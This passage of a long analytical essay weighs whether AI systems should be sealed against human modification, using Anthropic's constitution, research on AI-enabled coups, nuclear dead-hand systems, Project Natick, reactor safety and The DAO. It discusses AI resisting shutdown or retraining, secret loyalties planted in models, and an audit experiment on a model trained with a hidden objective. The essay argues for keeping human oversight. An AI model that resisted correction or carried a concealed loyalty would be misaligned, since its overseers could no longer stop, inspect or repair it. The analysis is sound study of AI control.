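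Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, goes further than the law. In January 2026 it published a constitution that describes how it wants Claude to behave and that it uses in training. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. Much like Davidson and colleagues, it reasons that such seizures have needed many people to cooperate, and that an AI doing those people's work should be able to refuse as they could.

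The same document asks Claude not to undermine legitimate human efforts to oversee and correct it. Claude may object, and may decline a task as a conscientious objector, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, copy itself elsewhere, or resist shutdown or retraining. The document also says that if Claude has strong evidence that someone has stolen its weights, or that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, it should withdraw its help and become passive. Even then, it should not deceive anyone or resist shutdown or retraining.

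An AI that resists thieves and corrupt operators has to decide who they are, and it may decide wrongly. If its goals are faulty, it may mistake an engineer who comes to fix them for an attacker. People could also use fake evidence to trick it into resisting honest operators. An AI that only stops helping does much less damage when it is mistaken.

This distinction between refusing and resisting removes much of the case for a seal. If the danger is a tyrant who gives orders, an AI can refuse to help him and still let its makers inspect it, retrain it and switch it off. A model may not refuse reliably, though, because a constitution describes what its makers want and doesn't guarantee that they get it. Davidson and colleagues recommend that several independent groups try to make each model break its rules.

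Refusal does not stop someone who has the model's weights, because they could retrain a passive model until it obeyed. Davidson and colleagues note that any further training could in principle produce a model that ignores its original rules, and that technical staff do such training all the time. Protection therefore has to come from outside the model, through restrictions on who may change it and records of every change. This is a good reason to limit the power to modify the model, but it is a reason to abolish that power only if no set of human guards is good enough.

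### Who writes the goals, and who can check them

Sealing an AI system may make a later power grab harder, but it makes lock-in more likely, because nobody can later remove the influence of the last person to change the system. Davidson and colleagues warn that the leaders of a successful coup could stay in power indefinitely by using AI to preserve and pursue their goals. Such leaders would have a strong reason to seal their AI, since that would protect it from later conspirators and from any lawful government that wanted to undo the coup. A Forethought essay on whether people should hand important moral decisions to AI lists both power grabs and lock-in among the worries.

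Yudkowsky tried to meet this objection by writing no final values into the machine. He complained that designers drew up "Four Great Moral Principles" without asking what would happen if the principles were wrong. In his scheme, the machine would work out what people would want after more thought, and if they would not want such a machine, it would replace itself or shut down. But someone still has to write the procedure for working that out, and he saw that a mistake in it could become permanent. For example, if the machine started by giving each individual a separate wish, nobody could later change the rules by which those individuals affect one another.

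A note that Yudkowsky added to Arbital's page in 2023 gives an example of how easily such mistakes slip through. The page had mentioned a "parliamentary model", by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, as a way to give weight to a minority that cares strongly about something. Delegates for different moral views bargain over decisions, and if they fail to agree, a lottery makes one of them dictator. Thomas Cederborg pointed out what happens if 1 per cent of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else. Suppose that hell would be a hundred times as bad as a heaven would be good, and that every other dictator would create a heaven. Then the lottery is worth this much to the other 99 per cent:

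0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01

This is slightly worse than nothing, so the majority would give the malicious few all the world's resources to keep the bargaining from failing. Yudkowsky agreed that this was reason enough to reject the lottery. He added that anyone who could not reliably spot such a problem, possibly including himself, was not reliably smart enough to carry out his proposal. Cederborg's discovery helped because the scheme existed only on paper, and it would have come too late if the scheme had already been running in a sealed machine.

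*Maximum Entropy Morality Metaplastic Constitutionalism And The Dynamic Virtues* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, argues that an AI should protect a minimum of welfare for existing beings, along with the institutions that people need to go on developing their moral views. It rejects both a final morality written in advance and unconditional obedience to one person or group. Its proposal would leave more undecided than Sledge's directive did. But if the builders sealed the rules that protect those institutions, a flaw in those rules would be as permanent as any other sealed flaw.

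Outsiders also have to worry that the builders sealed in a secret loyalty. TEE_HEE's followers could read the program that the hardware had measured, but a modern AI model consists largely of numbers that no one can read like a program. A matching fingerprint doesn't reveal a loyalty that the makers planted before recording the fingerprint. Davidson and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams of auditors to find it. The teams with access to the training data succeeded, while a team that could only question the model failed.

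The builders could reply by letting auditors examine everything before they seal the system. This would be much better than asking for trust, but the auditors could use only the detection methods available at the time. Davidson and colleagues fear that auditors with weaker AI than the developer's may miss a well-hidden loyalty. If the builders gave up only the power to modify the system, later auditors could examine it again with better tools, but finding a hidden loyalty would protect people only if someone could still stop the system.

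## Commitments that cannot be called off

A designer may also seal a system to make a threat believable. Leaders who threaten to answer an attack with nuclear weapons may find, once it comes, that retaliating would only bring worse destruction on their own people. An enemy who expects them to decide against retaliating has little reason to fear the threat. One remedy is to let a machine retaliate and leave nobody able to stop it, as the builders of Colossus did. Political scientists call this a problem of credible commitment, which *Bargaining and Dynamic Commitment* (Slantchev, 2005) explains as the ability to make credible promises and threats.

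### Why fewer options can be worth more

The economist Thomas Schelling explained in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) why losing an option can help. He wrote that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, he recalls that the idea came to him in graduate school while reading reviews of a book on game theory, and that he then saw it used in years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

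Suppose a buyer would pay up to 300,000 dollars for a house and the owner would accept as little as 250,000. Any price in between suits both, so each can hope that the other will give way. If the buyer can prove that he is unable to pay more than 255,000, the owner has to take that or lose the sale.

Deterrence follows the same logic. Suppose an attacker is thinking of seizing some territory, and the defender has threatened nuclear retaliation. The numbers below are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

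| What happens | Attacker | Defender |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | 0 | 0 |
| Attack, and the defender backs down | +10 | −50 |
| Attack, and the defender retaliates | −100 | −100 |

The threat to retaliate fails if the defender can still back down. Once attacked, the defender would lose 50 by backing down and 100 by retaliating, so the defender backs down. The attacker foresees this, attacks and gains 10. Now suppose that a machine retaliates automatically and the attacker knows it. The attacker would now lose 100 by attacking, so he doesn't attack, and the defender avoids the loss of 50 by having given up the option to back down.

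The attacker doesn't have to be certain of retaliation, though. If its probability is b, an attack is worth this much to him:

10(1 − b) − 100b = 10 − 110b

The result is negative once b exceeds 1/11, or about 9 per cent. A leader who might retaliate out of anger or confusion can therefore deter this attacker without a machine. Schelling wrote of a "threat that leaves something to chance". *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) retells his example of two climbers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge until the other gives in.

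The machine deters an attacker only if the attacker knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet leader installs an automatic device that will destroy all human life, but has not yet announced it when a rogue American commander sends out his bombers. In the game, an attacker who hasn't heard of the machine expects to gain 10 and so attacks, and both sides lose 100.

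Even announcing that a launch system has no off switch may not deter an enemy. The defender would do best with a secret off switch, which would frighten the enemy just as much and still let the defender ignore a false alarm. The enemy can work this out, and so has reason to doubt the announcement. The makers of TEE_HEE had a similar problem and partly solved it with hardware that let strangers check the program, but a government is unlikely to let its enemy examine its launch software and every cable leading to it.

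Schwartz and Horowitz tested whether automatic threats are more convincing. They asked people in Britain to imagine that Russia invades Estonia in 2030 and that Vladimir Putin threatens a nuclear strike if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft there. Some respondents read that Putin would make the final decision, others that a computer would. Among 800 members of the public in 2023, those who read about the computer thought a strike over 12 percentage points more likely. Twenty per cent of them strongly opposed defying the threat, compared with 10.9 per cent of the others. In a second survey of about 1,060 people, the researchers left out who would make the final decision. Respondents still found the automatic threat more believable, but the difference in their willingness to defy it was no longer statistically significant.

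They then showed both versions to 117 members of the British Parliament. The politicians found the two threats about equally believable, estimating the chance of a strike at 39.1 per cent with the computer and 38.5 per cent without it. Yet they were about 9 percentage points less likely to support defying the automatic threat. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have been less sure of their estimate for the computer, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to a machine.

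This is fairly weak support for automatic threats among the people who would have to respond to one. In the scenario, British and American intelligence had also confirmed that the machine was switched on, so nobody had to wonder whether Putin was bluffing. Schwartz and Horowitz say their findings are no reason to build such a system.

*Reason Divorced from Reality* (2006), a critique of Schelling's theory of bargaining, places the theory in an American tradition of preferring technical fixes and military force to political insight and diplomacy. The game above is open to this criticism because it treats the attacker's gain of 10 as given, while a diplomat would try to make the territory less worth seizing.

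### The Doomsday Machine

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), Herman Kahn, a nuclear strategist at the RAND Corporation, imagined an extreme form of automatic retaliation, a device whose only function is to destroy all human life. Air Force Magazine reprinted the passage as *Herman Kahn's Doomsday Machine* (2014). A computer links the device, perhaps thousands of feet underground, to hundreds of sensors across the United States. If, say, five nuclear bombs explode over the country, the device goes off.

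According to the magazine, Kahn wanted to use the machine to show how absurd it was to believe, as many then did, that any nuclear war would be total, automatic and unstoppable. He was not proposing to build it. He listed six qualities a deterrent should have, reproduced in a Hudson Institute paper, and his machine does well on most of them.

| Quality | Does the Doomsday Machine have it? |
|---|---|
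| Frightening | Yes |
| Inexorable | Yes, since nobody can stop it |
| Persuasive | Yes, if the enemy knows about it and believes that it works |
| Cheap | Yes: Kahn supposed a price of 10 billion dollars |
| Not prone to accidents | Doubtful |
| Controllable | No |

The machine is cheap partly because it needs no missiles or bombers. Its owner could keep it on home territory, as Daniel Ellsberg, Kahn's colleague at RAND, explains in a book extract published by the Chicago broadcaster WTTW.

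Kahn's view on accidents is less clear. He says the machine minimises the probability of accidents or miscalculations, in words that the magazine cut and Quotewise's *Herman Kahn* preserves. But he calls the machine an ideal deterrent only "barring such things as coding errors", and people who can't stop a machine have no protection against those errors.

Kahn rejected the machine because nobody could control it. He wrote that however well it deterred, one still had to ask what would happen if it failed, and a failure "kills too many people and kills them too automatically". An off switch would not have satisfied him, because if leaders could reliably control the machine, a few individuals would hold the power of life and death over the entire world, and he doubted that any government would spend billions to give it to them. His objection therefore concerns what the machine does as much as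 who can stop it, and it might not rule out a sealed system that can do less damage.

Kahn also considered using the machine against lesser offences. The computer would monitor world affairs and destroy the world if the Soviet Union broke a published code of prohibitions. The Soviets would then rush to build their own, and the first paragraph of each side's code would probably forbid the other side's machine. Schelling's advice has the same weakness whenever both sides can follow it. In the game of chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws his steering wheel out of the window should win, but if both drivers do so, neither can steer away.

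### Perimeter

Kahn thought that neither superpower would build a Doomsday Machine, because both were too content with the world as it was to run such a risk. The Soviet Union did build a system that could have launched a retaliatory strike after its leaders were dead. Its name was Perimeter, and it is also known as the Dead Hand. The account in Schwartz and Horowitz and the one in HFUnderground's *Dead Hand System*, a wiki page, agree on the main steps once someone had switched the system on:

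1. Sensors measured radiation, ground shock and air pressure for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory.
2. If the signs were there, the system checked whether its communication links to the military leadership still worked.
3. If they did, and no further signs of attack followed, it shut down after a delay, probably of between 15 minutes and an hour.
4. If the links were dead, it passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker.

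Beudot writes in *Nuclear Nihilism, Creating the Soviet Dead Hand* that the system had three duty officers in its bunker. After an attack, command missiles would have flown over the Soviet Union and broadcast launch codes to the surviving nuclear missiles, including those whose crews had died.

On this account, Perimeter was only partly sealed. It bypassed the leaders only when they could no longer decide, and it left the last step to officers who could refuse. An American planner could not have known whether those officers would obey, but in the game above, a one-in-eleven chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack.

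Other accounts disagree about how much the officers mattered. *The Dead Hand* (2009) reports that the arms expert Bruce Blair revealed the first details in 1993, and that interviews with former Soviet officials, declassified later, raised the possibility that Perimeter was fully automatic. The interviews also cast doubt on its reliability and on whether the Soviets ever fully deployed it. RAND calls it an automated system that allows a launch without oversight or real-time commands from national leaders, a description that fits with or without officers in the bunker. The starting date also varies, from 1983 in The Citizen's *Dead Hand's nuclear revenge* to 1985 in Beudot.

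According to West Hawaii Today (2012), Valery Yarynich, a Soviet colonel who worked on Perimeter, thought keeping the system secret was utter stupidity, because it could deter only an enemy who knew about it.

The secrecy makes more sense if the Soviets built Perimeter to restrain their own side, as a Wired article quoted in WarfareSims' *Perimeter, again* reports. Yarynich was also a source for this explanation. Leaders who knew their country could hit back even after their deaths had less reason to launch early in a crisis, on a warning that might be false. Perimeter could have had this effect even if no American ever heard of it.

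### The false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty in a Soviet early-warning bunker when the sirens went off. *The Soviets once tasked an AI with our mutually assured destruction*, by Imbrie and Buchanan, describes a screen flashing the word "launch". The system reported one missile, then two more, then another two. Petrov decided the computer was wrong and did not pass the warning up the chain of command. Schwartz and Horowitz write that the Soviet leadership might have ordered immediate retaliation if he had.

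Petrov could disbelieve his instruments. Designers can give a machine rules for rejecting suspicious data, but only for the kinds of error they anticipated.

Petrov's case is a stronger argument against machines that launch on a warning than against Perimeter. His false alarm reported missiles in flight, which would not have set off Perimeter, because it needed signs of an explosion on Soviet soil and then dead communication lines. RAND nevertheless lists a false indication by Perimeter among its three main routes to an unintended nuclear war.

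People can also make a machine's errors worse. The Soviets used a computer program called VRYAN to estimate the risk of an American first strike. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, the Soviets fed it selected data that tended to confirm their fears, and its biased results contributed to another scare in 1983, when Soviet nuclear forces went to higher readiness during a NATO exercise. Schwartz and Horowitz also warn of automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer too much. With this bias, the next officer in Petrov's position might accept a false alarm as real.

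### How many false alarms are too many

False alarms change the result of the game. Let p be the chance that a false alarm sets off the automatic machine in a given year and starts a war, at a cost to the defender of 100. Let q be the chance that an enemy attacks in that year if the defender can still back down, at a cost of 50. Assume for now that the machine deters every real attack and that people recognise every false alarm. The defender's expected losses per year are then:

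- with automatic retaliation, 100p
- with a revocable threat, 50q

Automatic retaliation is worse whenever p is greater than q/2.

In the original game, the attacker was sure to strike a defender who could back down, so q is 1 and the machine is the better choice unless its chance of a false alarm is above 50 per cent. Real enemies are seldom so confident or eager. If the chance of an attack is 2 per cent a year, the machine becomes the worse choice once false alarms exceed 1 per cent a year. One false alarm like Petrov's in the roughly 45 years of the Cold War is a rate of about 2 per cent a year, so a machine that launched on warning could easily have been the worse choice.

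The limit also depends on how bad the war would be. In general, automatic retaliation is worse when

p > q × (loss from backing down ÷ loss from war)

With a Doomsday Machine, the loss from war might be 10,000 instead of 100. With the other numbers unchanged, the machine is worth having only if it goes off by mistake less than once in 10,000 years. This is Kahn's objection in numerical form. The enemy runs the same risk of an accidental war without having chosen it, which may be one reason Kahn expected the machine to seem more provocative than almost anything short of an attack.

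Human error raises the limit. If people would believe a false alarm and retaliate with probability r, the revocable threat costs 50q + 100pr a year, and the machine is worse only when

p > q ÷ 2(1 − r)

With a 2 per cent chance of attack and officers who believe half of all false alarms, the limit rises from 1 to 2 per cent a year. If they believed every false alarm, the machine would never be worse, because it would make only the mistakes they would have made anyway. The value of keeping people in charge therefore depends on how many officers would do what Petrov did, and we can't learn that from his case alone.

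The assumption that the machine deters every attack is optimistic, because an enemy may doubt that it is switched on. Schwartz and Horowitz add that a third party could hack the machine to start a war between two others.

Some strategists have still argued for automation. Schwartz and Horowitz cite Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, who wrote in 2019 that the United States might need an AI-based automatic response system, because new weapons leave leaders so little time to react that a first strike could prevent any retaliation. They feared that leaders might be unable to retaliate, whereas Schelling's problem was that leaders might not want to. A system like Perimeter, with officers in a bunker, could address this fear without removing human judgement.

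### What governments have promised

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* notes that China's official summary made the same point and that the agreement was the first such step between the two countries. ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI*, a 2026 conversation with two former US officials, presents the agreement as only a starting point.

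The sentence is loose enough that Perimeter would satisfy it if the officers in the bunker really had a choice. A government might even claim that a leader who switched on a fully automatic system had made the human decision in advance. In September 2026, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposed that the two countries agree on a definition of "meaningful human control", so that they could not use the same words to justify different degrees of autonomy. He also proposed explicitly banning AI from deciding independently to use nuclear weapons. Neither government had endorsed these ideas when The Straits Times reported them in *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*.

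The UN General Assembly had gone further in December 2025. According to *Russia, China, and US Discuss Human Control Over Nuclear AI*, an article by the Russian news outlet Pravda.Ru, the Assembly's Resolution 80/23 calls for exclusive human control of nuclear command systems, and no nuclear-armed state supported it. Pravda.Ru reports that these states objected to vague language that could restrict military development.

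Donald Trump and Xi returned to the subject in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision that uses AI, and to launch no major military operation without a person taking part. The agreement he described, reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, covers far more than nuclear weapons, but keeping a person "involved" is a weaker requirement than human control. The Chinese account is even more general. According to the state news agency Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi said the two countries should work together to ensure that AI remains under human control.

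Vladimir Putin was also in Shenzhen, and all three leaders agreed to a joint declaration. The text, Global Times' *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), reaffirms that a nuclear war cannot be won and promises a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but it doesn't mention AI or human control of launches.

Few treaties support these promises. New START, which limited American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and that year's conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty ended without an agreed outcome. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) suggests that states may now find it easier to agree on the use of AI in nuclear forces than on other nuclear questions. Perry World House, a policy institute that Horowitz directs, is starting a project to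 find measures that the United States and China might both accept. Russia, which inherited Perimeter, may be harder to bring in. Schwartz and Horowitz list China, France, Britain and the United States as having committed to limits on AI in nuclear command, but they do not list Russia.

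## Preventing mistakes in operation and maintenance

The President in *Colossus* justified the machine by saying that everyone makes mistakes. Engineers argue more modestly that people who service or override machines sometimes break them, so a machine that nobody can touch may fail less often.

Evidence that maintenance can cause breakdowns dates back to the Second World War, when the biologist C. H. Waddington studied the maintenance records of British aircraft that hunted submarines. Mechanics inspected each aircraft after every 50 hours of flying. Waddington found that breakdowns were most common just after an inspection and became rarer as the hours went by, the opposite of what should have happened if the inspections had worked as intended. Apparently the mechanics were disturbing parts that had been working well.

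The argument has two forms, and each needs its own evidence because they take away different powers. One is for removing physical access to the hardware, which also means that nobody can replace a broken part. The other is for removing an override, usually for a few minutes or hours, so that operators can't interrupt a safety function.

### A data centre on the sea floor

In June 2018, Microsoft's Project Natick lowered a steel cylinder holding 864 servers in dry nitrogen to the sea floor off Orkney, Scotland, 117 feet down. Ben Cutler, who led the project, hoped the servers would last longer if they were left alone. In Data Center Knowledge's *Why Microsoft Thinks Underwater Data Centers May Cost Less* (2018), he said that people who fix things are "also likely to cause some other problem". If a server broke, the team took it offline and left it in place.

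Microsoft raised the cylinder in July 2020 and reported that its servers had failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. DCD's *Microsoft confirms Project Natick underwater data center is no more* reports that, over 25 months and eight days, six of 855 servers failed at sea and eight of 135 failed on land, or 0.7 per cent against 5.9 per cent. An earlier report, ITPro's *Microsoft retrieves underwater data centre after two years*, gives eight failures among all 864 servers at sea, which would make the ratio closer to one-sixth. The ratio is uncertain in any case because so few servers failed. On DCD's counts, a standard 95 per cent interval puts the failure rate on land between about 2.6 and 29 times the rate at sea. Luck is unlikely to explain the whole difference, but the eightfold figure is too imprecise to rely on.

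It is also unclear how much of the difference came from keeping people out. The servers at sea were kept in nitrogen, without the oxygen that corrodes metal, and their surroundings were drier, colder and steadier in temperature. Microsoft hypothesised that the main reasons were the nitrogen and the absence of people bumping into components. According to DCD, the land servers sat in a normal data centre, so the two groups differed in all these conditions at once. Locking an ordinary, air-filled server room on land for two years would better isolate the effect of keeping people out.

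Microsoft also kept control of the software, operating the cylinder from a station on shore once it was on the sea floor. More than 18 groups in the company used the servers, and in 2020 the team lent some of the servers' capacity to COVID-19 research. That spring, the data link to the company's network was due to expire before the team could raise the cylinder, and new equipment would have taken two or three months to arrive. Engineers rebuilt the connection in software and kept the servers online. If Microsoft had locked itself out of the software as well as the cylinder, it might have lost some of the data it had put the cylinder there to collect.

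Microsoft has since dropped the project. Noelle Walsh, who ran the company's data-centre operations, told DCD that it had worked but that she was not building subsea data centres anywhere. Experts told ITPro that the idea had never been practical for businesses (*Microsoft scrapped its 'Project Natick' underwater data center trial*).

### The price of no repairs

A sealed cylinder has fewer failures, but each one is permanent. As an illustration, suppose that servers fail at 4 per cent a year in an ordinary data centre and at 0.5 per cent in a sealed one, the same ratio that Microsoft reported. If nobody replaces anything, the share still working after *n* years is (1 − annual failure rate)ⁿ:

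| Annual failure rate | After 1 year | After 5 years | After 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 96% | 82% | 66% |
| 0.5% | 99.5% | 98% | 95% |

An ordinary data centre can keep a larger share of its servers running than the sealed cylinder, even though they fail eight times as often, because technicians replace the ones that fail. If they do so within a week, about 0.08 per cent of the servers are out of action at any moment (4 per cent a year divided by 52 weeks). The sealed cylinder passes that level after eight weeks and keeps losing servers until someone hauls it up.

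The owner saves money by not having to staff the building or stock spare parts, and Cutler pointed out that after five years there would be much better hardware to buy anyway. A company with plenty of spare servers can accept a 2 per cent loss, but the owner of a single sealed machine with one irreplaceable job can't spread the risk.

The figures in the table also apply only if servers fail one at a time, whereas a leak would have destroyed all of them. If the chance of a leak were 1 per cent a year, the expected share still working after five years would fall from 98 to about 93 per cent, a bigger drop than all the separate failures together would cause.

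### Data centres in orbit

Satellites are in the same position, since technicians can't visit them. Companies have begun to test whether they could run AI in orbit. Beals (2026) announced on 1 October, in *Our Project Suncatcher prototype satellite is in orbit*, that Google's first test satellite had launched. It has four of Google's AI chips and about a kilowatt of solar power, according to Free Press Journal's *AI Data Centres In Space?*, and two more satellites should follow in 2027. In November, the US Federal Communications Commission allowed SpaceX to launch up to a million satellites as orbital data centres. New Atlas' *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation* reports that SpaceX must have the first one working by 25 November 2033 or lose the authorisation.

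Google's chips seem able to withstand the radiation in orbit. Agüera y Arcas, Beals and colleagues (2025) tested them in a proton beam for *Towards a future space-based, highly scalable AI infrastructure system design*. A chip should absorb about 750 rad (a unit of radiation dose) in five years. The memory began to behave irregularly only at 2,000 rad, and the dose caused no permanent failure even at 15,000. But a particle can also flip a bit without damaging the chip, and the program then continues with a wrong number. The researchers saw about one such silent error per 17 rad, or roughly nine a year for each chip in orbit. They think this rate is probably acceptable when a finished model answers questions, but they want more study of its effect on training.

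*AI Infrastructure in Space* (2026) recommends that satellites accept secure updates to their models and drivers after launch, so engineers would keep control of the software, as with Natick.

Larger orbital data centres would need repairs too. Turyshev (2026), in *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers*, models a one-megawatt cluster with about 200 replaceable computing units. He estimates about 70 replacements a year for parts that fail or wear out, plus 323 to 349 planned upgrades. Most of the work therefore comes from hardware going out of date, which sealing the system would not prevent. He warns that designers who don't plan for maintenance will have to throw away whole satellites frequently, or will find that robots can't reach the parts they meant to replace.

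*Robots, Not Astronauts, Will Have to Fix Space Data Centers* (Tomaswick, 2026) reports Turyshev's conclusion that robots will have to do the repairs. Robots also make mistakes, and Turyshev wants no more than about one job in a thousand to need outside rescue after the robots have tried their own remedies. At roughly 400 jobs a year per megawatt, a one-gigawatt station at that limit would still need 400 rescues a year, so he aims for one in ten thousand at large scale. He keeps the option of sending people later, because they can diagnose failures that nobody modelled.

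Discarding satellites may not cost much more than servicing them. According to Universe Today's *Can Orbital AI Data Centers Ever Beat Earth on Price?*, another of Turyshev's papers finds that replacing only the computing modules would cut the cargo by 43 per cent but the cost of each completed calculation by only 10 per cent, because the processors are so expensive. An owner might reasonably give up repairs to save trouble and could still send up a replacement, which the builders of Colossus could not do.

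### Actions that must run to completion

Nuclear engineers use the other form of the argument. IEEE 603, a standard for nuclear power plant safety systems that US regulators have written into their rules, requires "completion of protective action". Once a safety system starts, automatically or by hand, it must carry out its whole planned sequence, and an operator must deliberately reset it before it returns to normal. Electrical engineers can do this with a "seal-in" circuit, in which a signal closes a relay that then feeds itself current and stays closed after the signal ends.

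The rule guards against signals that come and go. Suppose the pressure in a reactor falls far enough to start the emergency pumps and then recovers slightly. Without a seal-in, the pumps might stop while the leak that caused the fall was still open. The rule also prevents an operator from cancelling the action by letting go of a button.

But the seal does little more than prevent operators from interrupting a safety action by accident. The same clause allows them to intervene deliberately. Other clauses require manual controls for starting protective actions, ways to test the equipment, and a design that makes faulty parts easy to find and repair.

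### Three Mile Island

The accident at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, is the best argument for stopping operators from interfering. Early on 28 March 1979, while workers were trying to clear a blockage in the water-purifying equipment, the main pumps supplying water to the plant's steam generators stopped. The reactor shut down within seconds. Backup pumps started, but their water could not get through because someone had left two valves closed, probably after a test two days earlier. Operators found the closed valves and opened them after eight minutes.

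Meanwhile a relief valve had opened to lower the pressure and then stuck open. A light in the control room went out when the valve received the electrical command to close, so the operators believed it had closed. Cooling water was escaping through the valve. After about two minutes, emergency pumps automatically began to force water into the reactor. The operators saw the water level rising in the pressuriser, a tank connected to the reactor, and concluded there was too much water. They turned off one pump and cut back the flow from the other. About half of the core eventually melted.

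A presidential commission under John Kemeny concluded that the Three Mile Island accident would have been fairly insignificant if the operators had left the emergency cooling on. It also blamed their training, confusing procedures, and a control room that did not show them what they needed to know. In 1977, operators at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had misread a stuck valve in much the same way, without serious damage, but a warning about this never reached the staff at Three Mile Island.

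In the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, an unbreakable rule against turning down the emergency pumps would have kept them running. But the leak ended, more than two hours in, because someone worked out what was happening and manually closed a second valve, which a seal covering every valve would have prevented. Regulators responded by leaving operators in control and requiring an instrument that showed how close the cooling water was to boiling, a reliable indication of whether the relief valve was open, and clearer conditions for turning down the emergency pumps.

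### Chernobyl

At Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, operators also disabled safety systems. On the night of 25–26 April 1986, they were testing whether a slowing turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps. They had switched off the emergency cooling system and blocked some of the signals that would have shut down the reactor. They ran it at much lower power than planned and with most of its control rods pulled out. When they pressed the emergency shutdown button, however, the power surged within seconds and destroyed the reactor.

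The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group's first report on the Chernobyl accident, in 1986, relied on Soviet accounts and mainly blamed the operators. Its later report, INSAG-7 (1992), put much more weight on the reactor's design. Each control rod had a section of graphite below the part that absorbed neutrons. When a fully raised rod started downwards, the graphite pushed water out of the bottom of the core. Water absorbs more neutrons than graphite does, so lowering the rods to shut down the reactor at first sped up the reaction there. Specialists had seen this effect at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983, but nobody had corrected it at Chernobyl. INSAG-7 also found that switching off the emergency cooling had not affected the outcome, and that the rules had allowed some of the actions the operators had been blamed for.

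INSAG-7 still faulted the operators, who had brought the reactor into a dangerous state that nobody had properly studied. But a rule against blocking the automatic shutdown might not have saved the reactor, because an automatic shutdown would have used the same rods. Preventing operators from interrupting a protective action improves safety only if the action itself is safe. After the accident, engineers were able to change the rods and fuel in the remaining reactors of this type because they still had access to them.

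### From reactors to AI

A reactor's protection system is a good candidate for sealing because it has a narrow job, it moves the plant towards a known safe state, and engineers can test it in advance. It inserts the control rods or starts the pumps when a measurement crosses a limit. But a reactor still needs cooling after it shuts down, as Three Mile Island showed, and at Chernobyl the prior checks had failed.

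A general AI system does not have such a narrow job. It is valuable because it can deal with requests and situations that nobody listed beforehand, so its builders can test only a sample of what it will do. Interrupting a reactor's cooling means overruling engineers who studied that situation, but an operator who interrupts a general AI may be the first person to see the situation it is in.

The safe state for a general AI depends on the job it is doing. Sealing the AI would also prevent operators from overriding its ordinary work, which has no natural end. A reactor's protective action, by contrast, finishes and leaves the operators in control of the plant.

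The worry about careless operators also applies to software. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate. A ban on updates would have prevented the crash, but the company sends such updates because attackers keep changing their methods. Many of the computers also recovered only after someone restarted them by hand and deleted the bad file. Testing each update on a few machines first would have caught the fault with far fewer drawbacks than a permanent seal.

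Parts of an AI system can still be narrow enough for the nuclear rule. A spending limit is one, but a shutdown routine is closer to what IEEE 603 protects. Once an authorised person has started it, the routine could finish open transactions, save records and cut the power, and neither the AI nor a hurried colleague could cancel it halfway. Applied this way, the rule protects operators' ability to stop the AI, although it first seemed to support sealing the AI against them.

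## What happens when a sealed system is wrong

A machine that nobody can reach is safe from the mistakes of the people who would have serviced it. Its designers may have made mistakes too, though, and those stay inside when the seal closes. Correcting such a mistake takes four steps:

1. Someone notices that the system is doing something wrong.
2. Someone diagnoses the fault, which means finding out what causes it.
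3. Someone stops the harm.
4. Someone repairs the cause, so that the harm does not come back.

If the system has a safe state, its operators can stop it before looking for the cause. Whether or not it has one, they have to stop the harm before it becomes permanent, and they may have seconds or weeks to do so.

Each of the five powers that operators can give up matters most for a particular step.

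| Power given up | What becomes harder | What operators can still try |
|---|---|---|
| Inspect | Diagnosing a fault, and noticing one that does not show in the output | Judging the system by its behaviour |
| Instruct | Limiting the harm by giving the system another task | Stopping it altogether |
| Stop | Ending the harm at its source | Warning or shielding the people affected |
| Modify | Repairing the cause | Switching the system off, or building a better one |
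| Replace | Giving a better system the old one's keys, money or role | Running a new system beside the old one |

In several well-documented cases, a barrier worked as designed, and people lost their money or their lives as a result.

### The DAO

The DAO was an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum blockchain. Investors bought its tokens with ether, Ethereum's currency, and voted on which projects to fund. In 2016 it held about a seventh of all ether. Investors did not have to trust a manager, because no manager could pause or rewrite the contract.

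An investor who wanted to leave The DAO could call a function named "split", which moved their share into a smaller fund called a child DAO. The contract paid out before it updated its records. On 17 June 2016 an attacker exploited this with a program that called the function again from inside the first call and collected the same share many times. The attacker moved about 3.6 million ether this way.

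People noticed and diagnosed the fault within hours. Buterin (2016), one of Ethereum's founders, described it in *CRITICAL UPDATE Re* on the Ethereum Foundation's blog while the theft was still going on. Stopping the attacker was harder because the contract had no switch for doing so. The DAO's own rules happened to keep him from taking the ether out of his child DAO for at least about 27 more days. Buterin described a plan for the miners, who ran the network's computers, to reject any transaction that took ether out of the DAO or its children. Developers dropped the plan when researchers found that it would let attackers clog the network cheaply. Meanwhile, a group of friendly hackers named Robin Hood used methods similar to the attacker's to "steal the money back" (Fortune, 2016), with partial success.

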